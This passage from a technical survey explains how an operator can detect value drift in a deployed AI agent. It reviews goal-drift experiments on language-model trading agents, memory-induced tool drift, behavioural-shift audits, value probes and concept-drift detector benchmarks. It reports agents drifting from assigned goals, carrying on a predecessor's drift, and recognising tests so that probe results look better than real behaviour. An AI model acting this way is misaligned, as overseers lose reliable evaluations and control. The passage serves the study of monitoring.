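
A change in the agent's beliefs can also change the result. The agent may buy double-checks only because they prevent wrong refunds. If it learns that they catch more errors than it thought, it will buy more of them, even though it ranks correct and wrong refunds as before. The test then correctly detects a change in how the agent ranks purchases, but the agent's values, which concern outcomes, have not changed.

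### Dating a change in preferences

Aprem and Krishnamurthy extend the test to find when a ranking changed. They assume that the agent maximises a utility function v(x) until an unknown time τ, and v(x) + α · x from then on. The vector α gives a constant bonus per unit of each good. For each possible τ, a linear program checks whether some v and α could explain all the choices. In the shop example, a bonus for double-checks from the second day on makes the two choices consistent, but a bonus for messages alone doesn't.

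When the data are noisy, there may be no date that fits perfectly. The method then calculates how much the inequalities must be relaxed for each date, and picks the date that requires the least. A further test checks whether measurement noise could explain the remaining misfit. In a simulation with two goods, Aprem and Krishnamurthy compared the method with a CUSUM that was given the utility functions from before and after the change. They judged the results comparable, although their method was given neither function. However, the method can only find changes of the assumed form, and the noise test requires knowing how large the errors usually are. The shop could estimate this by repeatedly offering its frozen copy the same prices.

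The main example with real data comes from a 2005 Yahoo game in which players traded shares in technologies. The analysis treats search volume as the price and the trading price as the quantity chosen. For the wireless market, a stable ranking fits the data from 1 to 17 April but not the data up to 29 April. The method dates the change to 18 April and finds an added preference for WiMAX, a wireless standard for which Intel had just announced a chip.

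The players had probably not changed what they wanted from the game. They had learned something that made WiMAX shares more attractive. Aprem and Krishnamurthy also interpret the result as a change in the world, which is what they set out to detect. An operator who used the method on an agent and reported value drift could therefore be wrong about the cause, even if the date of the change was right.

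### Goal drift in simulated stock trading

Experiments on language-model agents usually assign a goal and measure how far the agent departs from it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated fund. The agent used tools to buy and sell shares in each simulated quarter. Its prompt set one of two goals, maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions, and each share served only one of them. In some runs, the agent also received emails and news articles containing arguments for the other goal but no order to switch.

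The control was a run of the same model without this pressure. If an agent put 80% of its available money into shares that served its goal in the control run and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. The team ran each condition with 20 random seeds. They counted any negative difference as zero before averaging, so random variation alone can produce a small positive score.

When the prompt only named the goal, the scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, had the highest scores with the profit goal, above 0.9. Adding a few sentences that told the agent to pursue only its own goal and ignore the other significantly reduced the drift in every case. This suggests that much of the drift came from how the agents interpreted an incomplete instruction.

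In another setting, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the less well the agents returned to their original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never scored above zero for drift in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, and it drifted only slightly by failing to sell old shares. All models drifted more by keeping shares they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones.

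To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length. Drift was usually much lower, so distance from the original instruction was not the main reason. When they replaced the agent's earlier actions with meaningless strings, drift grew with the number of strings. A model can continue a pattern of meaningless strings without valuing them, so repeating the kind of text already in its context can raise the drift score without any change in values. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because most of the correlations between the two settings were not statistically significant.

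At the end of the runs that combined pressure with a change of goal, the team also asked each agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong one, while GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. The match between the agents' answers and their actions is some evidence of a changed goal, but a model can also infer its answer from the trades in its context. Arike and colleagues make no claims about internal states. The goals came from prompts, and each test took place within one continuous history, so the experiment shows changed behaviour but not a lasting change in values.

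### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with seven newer models or model variants from 2025, using ten seeds. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted from the profit goal under 30 quarters of direct pressure to do so. GPT-4o mini, which the team included for comparison, still did.

The team then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal. All these runs started from the same drifted history, so they don't show how much the result depends on it. In a harder version, the earlier agent had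 also spent 32 quarters with a temporary goal, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters.

Something similar can happen in the shop when the operator replaces the model behind the agent but keeps the old notes and conversations. The new model may continue the old agent's behaviour even though its weights have no history with the shop. Running the new model once with the old notes and conversations and once without them would show how much of the drift came from them.

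The newer models failed in a different way. In the harder version, most of them put new money into profitable shares but kept the low-emission shares that the earlier agent had bought. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the prompt required the agents to use the whole budget. But an agent that names the right goal and makes every new purchase in line with it has probably misunderstood the task or carried it out poorly. In the main takeover test, making the requirement explicit was enough to move GPT-5-mini from imperfect to consistent performance, which suggests that its earlier failures came from gaps in its knowledge of the task rather than from its values.

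Another test comes closer to measuring values. Each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the team rewrote the original prompt so that low emissions appeared to have been the goal all along. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They may have preferred to continue, or may not have noticed the new prompt. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before acting usually switched to the new goal.

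A model's tendency to follow the prompt did not explain the results either. Qwen3-235B was among the models most prone to inherited drift, yet when the prompt and a user's message openly named opposite goals, it followed the prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models. In a second environment, where agents had to order an emergency-room queue by insurance status, most models recovered from an inherited history, but that version used only five seeds and a simpler task. The experiments show that an agent's history can change its behaviour, to a degree that depends on the model and the task, but they don't show that the models' values changed.

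### A user's preferences in the agent's memory

In the trading experiments, the pressure came from the current context. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the effect of stored memories. Its MEMDRIFT benchmark contains 105 scenarios from seven professional fields. In each, the agent has to call a tool and choose its settings while its memory describes the user's private habits. In one example, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. The agent should choose comprehensive data validation, but it may choose quick validation instead.

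The design separates the effect of the memories' content from the effect of having memories at all. Every model handles each scenario five times under each of three conditions: without memories, with neutral memories, and with memories of similar length and detail that express a bias such as impatience or thrift. A fixed rule then calculates the share of critical settings that changed for the worse compared with the run without memories. Across eight models, this share was 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones. The effect remained when three common memory systems stored and retrieved the preferences.

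These figures describe a worst case, because Dabas and colleagues revised each scenario several times to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Some of the effect came from shared words, such as "quick" in both the memory and the tool's settings. To test this, they gave each scenario the memories from another scenario with the same bias but no shared terms. Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the effect and GPT-5.4 showed 41%. A general tendency, such as favouring speed over caution, therefore carried over to tasks the memories weren't written for.

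The team also compared Llama 3.3 70B's internal activations under an instruction to favour, say, low cost or speed with those under the opposite instruction. This comparison gave a direction for each bias. Biased memories shifted the activations in the same direction as the explicit instruction. Shifting the activations back restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 drifted calls.

Of the three experiments, MEMDRIFT comes closest to showing changed values, because the agent changes how it trades safety against cost or speed, and the change carries over between tasks. But the preferences in memory are the user's, and the agent may falsely believe that the user wants them applied at work. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its share of worsened settings from 0.50 to 0.33. The share with neutral memories was 0.07, so the instruction removed about 40% of the excess. The rest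 could reflect a real shift in priorities or a failure to judge relevance. MEMDRIFT establishes that memories changed behaviour, but each test is a single tool call, so it doesn't show whether a shift in priorities would last.

### Testing for a shift in behaviour

Before asking about values, the operator can test whether a particular behaviour has shifted by more than an acceptable amount. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give both the old and the current model the same prompts. A behaviour score rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example by how toxic it is. For each prompt, the test updates a gambler's wealth, starting from $1:

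Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

Here b is the old model's score, b′ is the current model's, and ε is the tolerance. The function φ is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts to recognise scores more typical of the old model. The test defines the distance between the two models as the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The bet is then fair or unfavourable, so raising an alarm at $20 again limits the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 5%.

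The same formula gives a lower limit on the delay. With a distance of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.0038, the logarithm of the wealth grows by at most 0.045 per prompt on average, so reaching $20 takes at least about 67 prompts.

In the first experiment, the team removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning them, and saved ten versions of each. With the tolerance at zero, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, each using 2,000 prompts. When both sets of answers came from the same unchanged model, the test falsely reported a change in fewer than 5% of runs.

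A tolerance of zero is often too strict, since even a different sampling setting changes the distribution of answers. Richter and colleagues estimated that such a change shifted Llama 3's distribution by a distance of 0.0038, and used that as the tolerance. The test still detected all five versions of the model that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. As expected, detection became rarer as they raised the tolerance towards a version's true distance. For one version, the test raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs at two settings where the change was within the tolerance. This is more than 5%, but could be chance.

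In the second experiment, the score measured translation quality. The team set the tolerance to about 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with and without worked examples in its prompt. It then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, which translates much better. Nearly all of the 32 runs detected the difference within 100 prompts. The alarm was triggered by Aya's greater skill.

An alarm thus shows only a change in whatever the behaviour score measures. The shop could score each unjustified refund as 1 and compare the current agent's scores with those of its frozen copy. Both receive the same requests, so a change in the mix of requests alone cannot cause an alarm, but a lost skill can. Richter and colleagues also note that scoring complex behaviour such as deception is still an open problem, and that the test can miss isolated changes. For example, an agent that breaks the rules for one customer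 in ten thousand would hardly affect the distribution of scores.

### Designing value probes

A value probe is a fixed test task in which two outcomes compete, so the agent's choice shows which one it prioritizes. The trading simulation works this way because no share serves both goals. For the shop, the operator can write cases in which a customer who is not owed a refund demands one and threatens a bad rating, so the agent must choose between pleasing the customer and settling the claim correctly.

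Each case needs a matching control without the conflict. It contains the same purchase, the same rule and a message of similar length and tone, but the customer only asks whether a refund is due. If the agent answers correctly there and still pays under the threat, it has the skill and the knowledge that it needs. Suppose the shop runs 400 such pairs with both agents and gets these shares of wrong decisions:

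| | Without conflict | With conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 4% | 6% |
| Current agent | 5% | 21% |

The conflict adds 2 points to the frozen copy's error rate and 16 to the current agent's. General skill can't explain this 14-point difference. Its standard error is about 2.8 points if the cases are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain it either. The 1,600 runs cost $160, at 10 cents each.

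False beliefs and new incentives could still explain the 14 points. In a further version, the operator therefore states the return rule in the task and adds that the shop wants correct decisions regardless of ratings. The frozen copy should also run with the current prompt, because a new incentive in that prompt would then affect both agents. If only one cause is at work, the probes should give the following results:

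| Cause | Current agent, no conflict | Current agent, conflict | Current agent, conflict with rule and priorities stated | Frozen copy with current prompt, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| False belief about the return rule | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| False belief about the shop's priorities | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| New incentive in the prompt | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
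| Changed values | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

In practice, results will be proportions rather than a clear right or wrong. The pattern for changed values could also appear because the agent has become worse at following instructions that contradict its memory. The operator can check this with an unrelated instruction, such as signing every message with a new name when the notes give the old one. If the agent reliably follows that instruction but ignores the one about ratings, a general loss of this skill is unlikely.

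Varying the incentives shows what the agent is pursuing and how strongly. If it stops giving unjustified refunds once it learns that the customer can't leave a rating, it was pursuing the rating. If it continues, it may want the customer to be pleased. The operator can also vary the amount at stake. If the frozen copy gives in to threats only below $5 and the current agent does so up to $40, the current agent will pay up to eight times as much to avoid a complaint. The operator needs to test several amounts, rules and types of customer, because a single threshold could come from one remembered case.

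Value drift is also lasting by definition, so the operator should repeat the probes in fresh sessions over several weeks. The operator can then restore the old memory to help find where the change is stored. If the unjustified refunds stop when the operator removes a note that misstates the shop's policy, the change was in the agent's knowledge. If they depend on a note that tells the agent to keep customers happy at any cost, it is more reasonable to call the change a new value.

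None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann. An agent whose skill failed only when a rating was at stake would produce the same results as an agent whose values had changed. The probes assume that skill doesn't depend in this way on the outcome it is used to achieve. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the operator should state it with the result.

### Agents that recognise a test

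Value probes work only if the agent behaves in them as it would with real customers. An agent that recognises a probe may choose what it expects the tester to want, so its values appear stable. Menon and colleagues found some transcripts in which agents suspected a test, and suggest that this suspicion could have led the agents to follow the user's latest instruction instead of the original prompt.

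A difference between the current agent's results and the frozen copy's may also arise only because the current agent recognises more probes as tests. If the operator can read the agent's reasoning, comparing runs with and without signs of suspicion helps a little. But if 380 of 400 runs show such signs, only 20 without them are left for comparison, and an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. Reading the reasoning may also become less useful over time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-deployment tests, that several properties that let monitors catch an AI system are weakening.

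Probes built from real conversations, with ordinary names, typing errors and irrelevant details, are harder to recognise as tests than invented dilemmas. The operator can also look for the same conflict in live work by having people review a sample of demands from customers who had no claim and threatened a bad rating. If the agent grants 21% of these demands but only 6% of those in the matching probes, it may be recognising the probes as tests, or the probes may lack something that matters in the real cases. Either way, the 6% is a poor guide to what the agent does with customers.

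## Testing the monitor: what stream-learning benchmarks show

The shop can test a monitor before relying on it by running it on data that change at a known time. Researchers in stream learning, who study models that keep learning as new data arrive, have long used such benchmarks. A learner, usually a small classifier, receives one item at a time, predicts the answer, then receives the right answer and trains on it. The detector receives the error stream, a record of which predictions were right and which were wrong. Because the tester knows when the data changed, they can tell whether each alarm is correct or false.

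Four datasets come up often. Two of them, SEA and STAGGER, are artificial. A SEA item has three numbers, and the right answer depends on whether two of them add up to less than a threshold, which moves when the change happens. A STAGGER item has a size, a color and a shape, and the rule might switch from "small and red" to "green or circular". Both changes are real drift, because the same item can have a different right answer afterward.

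In INSECTS, the learner tells flying insects apart using real readings from an optical sensor, which vary with temperature. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, Reis and colleagues, 2020) orders the readings so that the temperature rises slowly from 20 to 40°C in one version and drops suddenly from 30 to 20°C in another. The learner isn't given the temperature. A version in random order contains no drift, so every alarm on it is false.

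The Electricity dataset holds records from the power market in New South Wales, and the learner predicts whether the price will rise or fall. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) tests detectors on the dataset's one well-documented change. On 2 May 1997, wholesale trade with neighbouring regions began, and three features that had been constant started to fluctuate. Nobody knows when else the market changed, so an alarm on another date could also be correct.

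### Accuracy is a poor measure of detection

Many studies reset the learner after every alarm and treat a gain in accuracy as evidence that the detector works. *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (Bifet, 2017) showed that a "non-change detector" can produce the same gain. Neighbouring items in a stream often have the same label, so a learner that keeps restarting on recent items does well even if its resets are unrelated to any change.

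Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, give figures for this effect. On Electricity, a naive Bayes classifier without a detector was right 76.3% of the time, and resetting it whenever DDM raised an alarm increased this to 82.4%. This gain may not reflect successful detection, because repeating the previous item's correct label, with no model, scored 84.8%. On the INSECTS data with sudden changes, where neighbouring items are less alike, repeating the previous label scored only 25.0%, compared with 53.6% for naive Bayes. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, also warns that accuracy may not reliably reflect detection quality.

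The shop would make the same mistake if it judged its monitor by whether the error rate fell after each alarm, because rolling the agent back or clearing its memory may lower the error rate for reasons unrelated to the alarm.

### Fourteen detectors on seven datasets

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira and colleagues scored the alarms themselves. They took seven real datasets, including Electricity, and shuffled each one to remove any changes it already contained. At a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through, they introduced one of four changes:

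- They removed every item with a high value in one feature.
- They put the features in a different order.
- They removed many of the items from one class.
- They gave every item of one class a different label.

Each change came in a sudden and a gradual version, and the team ran 50 trials for every combination of dataset and change. The learner was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. An alarm counted as correct if it came after the change began and within a set number of items after the change was complete. That limit ranged from 500 to 2,500 items, depending on the dataset. The shop would take 12.5 days to receive 2,500 requests, and a rise in its rate of wrong results from 10% to 15% would add about 125 wrong results over that time.

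The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of changes detected). It is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. These are the average F1 scores for sudden changes:

| Change | SEED | STEPD | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM | Page–Hinkley | ABCD(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High values removed | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
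| Features reordered | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Class thinned out | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Class relabelled | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

SEED and STEPD, which compare recent errors with earlier ones, most consistently ranked near the top. ABCD(X), which uses only the inputs, detected nearly every reordering of the features but could not detect relabelling, because relabelling leaves the inputs unchanged. GMA, a moving-average detector, had a recall of at least 0.97 for every kind of change, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct. Gradual changes were harder for most detectors.

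Even the best F1 scores look low, but a useful monitor can score low when changes are rare. Suppose the shop's monitor detects both of the harmful changes in a year and raises a false alarm every 50 days. Only two of its nine or so alarms are correct, so its F1 score is about 0.35, although the shop may be satisfied with the monitor. False alarms per month are a more useful measure for an operator than precision on a benchmark.

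Shuffling also makes the results nearly independent. Prati and de Faria found that detectors raise far more false alarms on data in natural order. The benchmark therefore can't show how many false alarms the shop would get during an outage or a holiday rush. The learner also receives every correct answer immediately, while the shop may wait 14 days for it. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

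### The same detector with a different learner

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, changed only the learner and measured the mean number of items between false alarms on one artificial stream with gradual changes:

| Learner | DDM | CUSUM | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 238,456 | 91,195 | 9,728 |
| Hoeffding tree | 1,408 | 70,801 | 6,846 |
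| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 23,130 | 28,891 | 4,365 |

At 200 requests a day, DDM would raise a false alarm about once every three years with naive Bayes and once a week with the Hoeffding tree. On a score that also includes delay and missed changes, DDM was the best of the three detectors with naive Bayes and the worst with the Hoeffding tree. The three-year figure may rest on only a few false alarms, but the difference between the learners is too large to ignore.

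A detector receives only the learner's errors, and learners make different errors on the same data. One may improve steadily while another gets worse whenever it restructures itself. In the shop, the agent takes the learner's place, so replacing the agent's model can change the monitor's false alarm rate even if the average error rate stays at 10%. The operator should therefore recalibrate the monitor after every replacement.

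Iovine and colleagues used their own simple learner in the main benchmark to compare detectors on equal terms. It divides the inputs into a grid and predicts the most common recent answer in the matching cell. They ran ten detectors with nine configurations of this learner on 16 datasets, some artificial and some from INSECTS. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the most changes but raised many false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. SEED was fast, and its score depended less on the learner's configuration, but it also tended to raise false alarms.

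Page–Hinkley was thus competitive here, although it was among the worst detectors in the tests by Cerqueira and colleagues. One reason is that Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each detector on the other six datasets, while Iovine and colleagues used default settings. The learners also differed. Cerqueira and colleagues report that their ranking largely held across five learners on relabelled Electricity data, but Page–Hinkley was an exception. Its F1 score was between 0.00 and 0.06 with four learners and 0.78 with the fifth, OzaBoost, where it tied for second place. The OzaBoost result makes it hard to accept their suggestion that Page–Hinkley has fundamental limitations.

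The scores also reward different things. F1 gives full credit to any alarm within the permitted window. The score used by Iovine and colleagues also falls with delay:

M₁ = (share of changes detected) × (1 − share of false alarms) × (1 − delay / longest permitted delay).

F1 and M₁ can rank the same two detectors in opposite orders. A detector that finds every change without a false alarm, but takes 80% of the permitted time, has an F1 of 1.0 and an M₁ of 0.2. A detector that finds 60% of changes and takes 10% of the permitted time, but whose alarms are false 40% of the time, has an F1 of 0.6 and an M₁ of 0.32. The benchmarks also count repeated alarms differently. If a detector raises five alarms after one change, Cerqueira and colleagues can count five correct alarms, while Iovine and colleagues count one.

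For these reasons, a published ranking is a weak basis for choosing the shop's detector. The operator can learn more by adding known faults to the agent's own stored results and measuring false alarms per month and days of delay in detecting the faults.

### Naming the type of change

Most detectors report only that something changed. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tests a monitor that also reports whether the change is real or virtual drift. It compares an older set of items with recent ones by training two classifiers to guess which set an item came from. One classifier uses only the inputs, and the other also uses the right answers. If the inputs alone reveal the set, the mix of inputs has changed. If the answers help beyond that, the right answer for a given input has changed. In terms of information theory,

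I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X),

where Z is the set, X the input and Y the right answer. The term I(Z; X) measures virtual drift, and I(Z; Y | X) measures real drift. With two sets of equal size, the total can't exceed ln 2, the information needed to tell them apart completely.

Because of this limit, the monitor has a third verdict, "incomparable", which it gives when I(Z; X) exceeds 90% of ln 2. The inputs then reveal the set almost perfectly, so the answers can add hardly any information, and a low value for real drift is meaningless. For example, if the shop switches from selling clothes to selling furniture, hardly any recent request resembles an old one, so no comparison could show whether the shop now treats the same request differently. After this verdict, the operator should collect new data.

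Oda ran the monitor on 40 streams, ten each with SEA changes, STAGGER changes, changes in the inputs alone, and no change. It raised no false alarms, detected all 30 changes and named the right type each time. With so few runs, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. The monitor took 500 to 1,650 items to detect a change, or up to eight days for the shop. ADWIN raised false alarms in 18% of runs and missed 60% of the SEA changes. At its default settings, DDM raised an alarm in 80% of the runs without a change.

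Oda's version of WATCH took only 34 to 51 items to detect the STAGGER changes. When set to avoid false alarms, it missed three of five SEA changes. The input changes in the main test were too small to trigger the "incomparable" verdict, so the perfect score is no evidence that this verdict works. If inputs and answers both change a lot, the monitor reports only real drift.

Knowing the type of drift saved effort. When only the inputs had changed (virtual drift), retraining the model after the alarm used 2,000 labelled items and raised accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points. Delaying the labels postponed detection of real drift by the same amount, but did not affect detection of virtual drift.

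However, real and virtual drift are both changes in the environment. The monitor compares requests and right answers and never uses the agent's own answers, so if the shop's agent lost its refund routine, the monitor would correctly report no drift while the error rate rose. If the operator replaced the right answers with the agent's decisions, the "real drift" term would respond when the agent decided similar requests differently. But it could also respond to a changed tool reply that the recorded inputs left out, and Oda did not test the monitor with the agent's decisions.

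### Planted changes for agents

Several benchmarks apply the same idea to language-model agents by changing the environment without telling the agent. In *AdaExploreBench*, the agent chooses among four actions in 256 simulated episodes from fields such as finance and healthcare. A hidden rule determines which action is best. Partway through, the benchmark replaces one factor in the rule and reverses the effect of another. A version without these changes serves as the control.

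In the benchmark, the agent also describes the rule before and after the change, and is scored on how well the difference between its two descriptions matches the actual change. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 63.7%, GPT-6 Sol 47.6% and Llama 3.1 8B 6.3%. These scores don't measure how often an agent would report a change that never happened, because the agent gives only one description in the control. Even the best agent's account would be an unreliable substitute for an outside monitor.

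*GLOVE* checks an agent's memory by comparing the result of an action with earlier results of the same action in the same situation. After repeated mismatches, it performs the action several more times and replaces the old memories with the new results. Because the action and situation are held fixed, a different choice by the agent can't explain a mismatch. A garbled memory could, but GLOVE's tests don't cover that case because they change only the environment.

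If results are random, checking takes many repetitions. GLOVE's formula for a reliable estimate with K possible results is

α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

where α is the number of repetitions, ε the permitted total error in the estimated probabilities and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it. With two possible results, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this gives 220 repetitions. The shop can repeat a tracking lookup 220 times, but not a refund.

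Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, study agents that use databases. In one example, an agent remembers which friend a phone number belongs to. The number then passes to someone else, and the agent sends that person the money. Their benchmark, StaleWorld, contains 787 tasks, each of which the agent performs six times with its memory carried over. In one version the database changes after the third time, and in another it stays the same. The drift effect is

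(change in success with drift) − (change in success without drift).

An agent that retrieved and trusted old notes succeeded 83.4% of the time before the database changed and 18.4% afterward. Its success hardly changed in the stable version, so the drift effect was −64.8 points. An agent without memory succeeded 68.9% of the time in the changed databases, so the new tasks were manageable and most of the loss came from trusting old notes. The agent with memory also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, compared with one for the agent without memory.

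StaleWorld also includes database changes that don't affect the right answer. One memory system stores checks alongside its notes and repeats them before using a note. It rejected all 537 notes whose basis had changed, and in 3,271 uses it never rejected a valid note because of a harmless change. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) also includes harmless changes in its benchmark for agents' stored skills. Without harmless changes, a detector that reacts to every edit would get a perfect score.

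### Checking the planted change and the grader

A failed run is informative only if the test itself worked. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) checks this before and after each run. Before an agent starts, scripts verify that the planned change happens once and at the right time, that it affects nothing else, that the task remains solvable, and that the grader distinguishes right results from wrong ones. After the run, separate code checks the stored records to see whether the agent received the information it was supposed to get. *EnvOS* excludes runs in which the test failed, so they don't count against the agent.

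In one experiment, a clinic moved an appointment after the agent had seen the original location. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 tasks when the confirmation page added nothing, in 2 when it included a reminder to check, and in 15 when it showed the new location. The environment changed in the same way each time, so how often the agent failed depended heavily on what the page displayed. An operator who plants a change should record what the agent was shown as well as what changed.

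Kadu and colleagues also tested their own checks by damaging the records of finished runs. The checks caught all 26 damaged runs in one set, but only 25 of 39 in a set that an outside program had generated. Simple log checks caught just 4 of those 39. Because the checks can miss damaged runs, even a carefully checked test can contain wrong labels.

### Benchmarks with changes in both agent and environment

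All the planted changes discussed so far are in the environment. *AgentEval* (2026) includes changes to both the agent and its environment, such as model updates, a harmlessly reworded prompt and a discontinued tool. Its method detected 94% of the declines in quality, and 88% of its reports were correct. The method also locates the step where quality fell, but neither detecting a decline nor locating it shows whether the agent or its environment caused it.

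In *TRACE*, Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) label the cause of each change. They planted one change in each of 1,918 step-by-step logs of simulated household tasks. The change could affect the environment, the agent's perception, its policy, the rules, or who was in control. To change the environment, for instance, they moved an object the agent needed later. To change the policy, they replaced ten steps with wrong actions, a repeated loop or needless turning.

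The team trained several models to identify the cause from the log. The best one had an average F1 across categories of 0.76 for which part of the system had changed and 0.87 for who was responsible. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.70 and 0.86. The paper breaks down errors by part for only one model. Most of that model's mistakes confused a changed environment with faulty perception, and it rarely confused changes in the environment with changes in the policy.

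An early version of the test revealed when each change began, because the program that planted the change also filled in a log field from that moment on. A model's average error in locating the start was 0.06 steps with this field and 8.4 steps without it, so only the results without the field count.

TRACE shows that a monitor can separate the two causes if the log contains the agent's actions and the faults are obvious. It is less informative about the shop's agent, whose shortened refund routine may produce steps that look reasonable. The changed policy in TRACE lasts ten steps within one task, while a persistent agent carries its change into later sessions. The models also trained on the same kinds of faults that appeared in the test. No log contains a changed grader or a change in both agent and environment. Li planted changes in a grader and in the product it scored, but did not separate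 the product from its environment. So none of these benchmarks tests everything the shop's monitor has to distinguish.

### A test with five conditions

The shop could build the missing test from its own records:

| Condition | What the tester changes | Records that should react | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing, or only harmless details | None | No change |
| Environment only | A return rule, a tool or the mix of requests | Live stream, frozen copy | Environment |
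| Agent only | A note, a stored routine or the model | Live stream, fixed test tasks | Agent |
| Both | One item from each of the two rows above | Live stream, frozen copy, fixed test tasks | Agent and environment |
| Grader only | The grading model or its instructions | Grader check, and the streams it marks | Grader |

In the environment-only condition, the tester has to lock the agent's memory. Otherwise the agent may learn from the change, and the run then belongs in the "both" condition. A separate series of runs with the memory unlocked can show how often the agent's learning hides the change before the monitor raises an alarm.

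The four changed conditions should raise the live error rate by similar amounts. If agent faults always added ten points and environment changes only two, a monitor could guess the cause from the size of the increase. The tester can check for such clues by using a simple classifier to predict the cause from the live stream alone. With four equally common causes, it should be right about 25% of the time. If it does clearly better, the test data reveal the cause, as the extra field did in TRACE.

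The monitor should give a separate verdict on the agent, the environment and the grader, with "undetermined" as a permitted answer. A misattribution is a verdict that something changed when it didn't. If both the agent and the environment changed and the monitor reports only the agent's change, the tester records an omission. *CARE* (2026) describes a similar approach in a customer-service system, which replays failures while varying the model, the instructions and the tools separately, and keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown" if it can't isolate the cause. The tester also has to report how often the monitor reaches a verdict, because a monitor that always answers "undetermined" makes no misattributions.

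### How many runs the test needs

If a monitor makes no misattributions in n independent runs, its true rate is below p with 95% confidence once (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 5%. For p = 5%, this takes 59 runs. If the tester allows for a few mistakes, the number rises:

| Misattributions found | Runs to show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
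| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

These numbers apply to each changed condition separately, because a monitor that nearly always misjudges changed graders could still have a low average misattribution rate. A run counts only if the monitor raises an alarm after the change, so if it misses a tenth of the changes, the tester needs about 66 runs to get 59 that count. To be 95% confident in the limits for all four changed conditions at once, the tester needs 86 runs that count in each condition, with no misattributions.

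A monitor with a true misattribution rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of passing the smallest test, which requires 59 runs without a mistake. Its chance rises to about 76% if the test uses 208 runs and allows up to five mistakes. The tester has to choose the number of runs and permitted mistakes in advance, because adding runs until the monitor passes would invalidate the limit.

The runs also need different faults. Suppose the tester plants 20 agent faults and generates 50 streams from each, and the monitor always misjudges one fault. One mistake in 20 faults is compatible with a true error rate of up to 22% among other faults of the same kind. Treating the 1,000 runs as separate tests would give 50 mistakes and a misleading upper bound of about 6%. The same problem applies to published results. Li found no misattribution in 60 runs on one dataset after a real version change, which puts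 the upper bound just below 5%, but only for that one change of grader.

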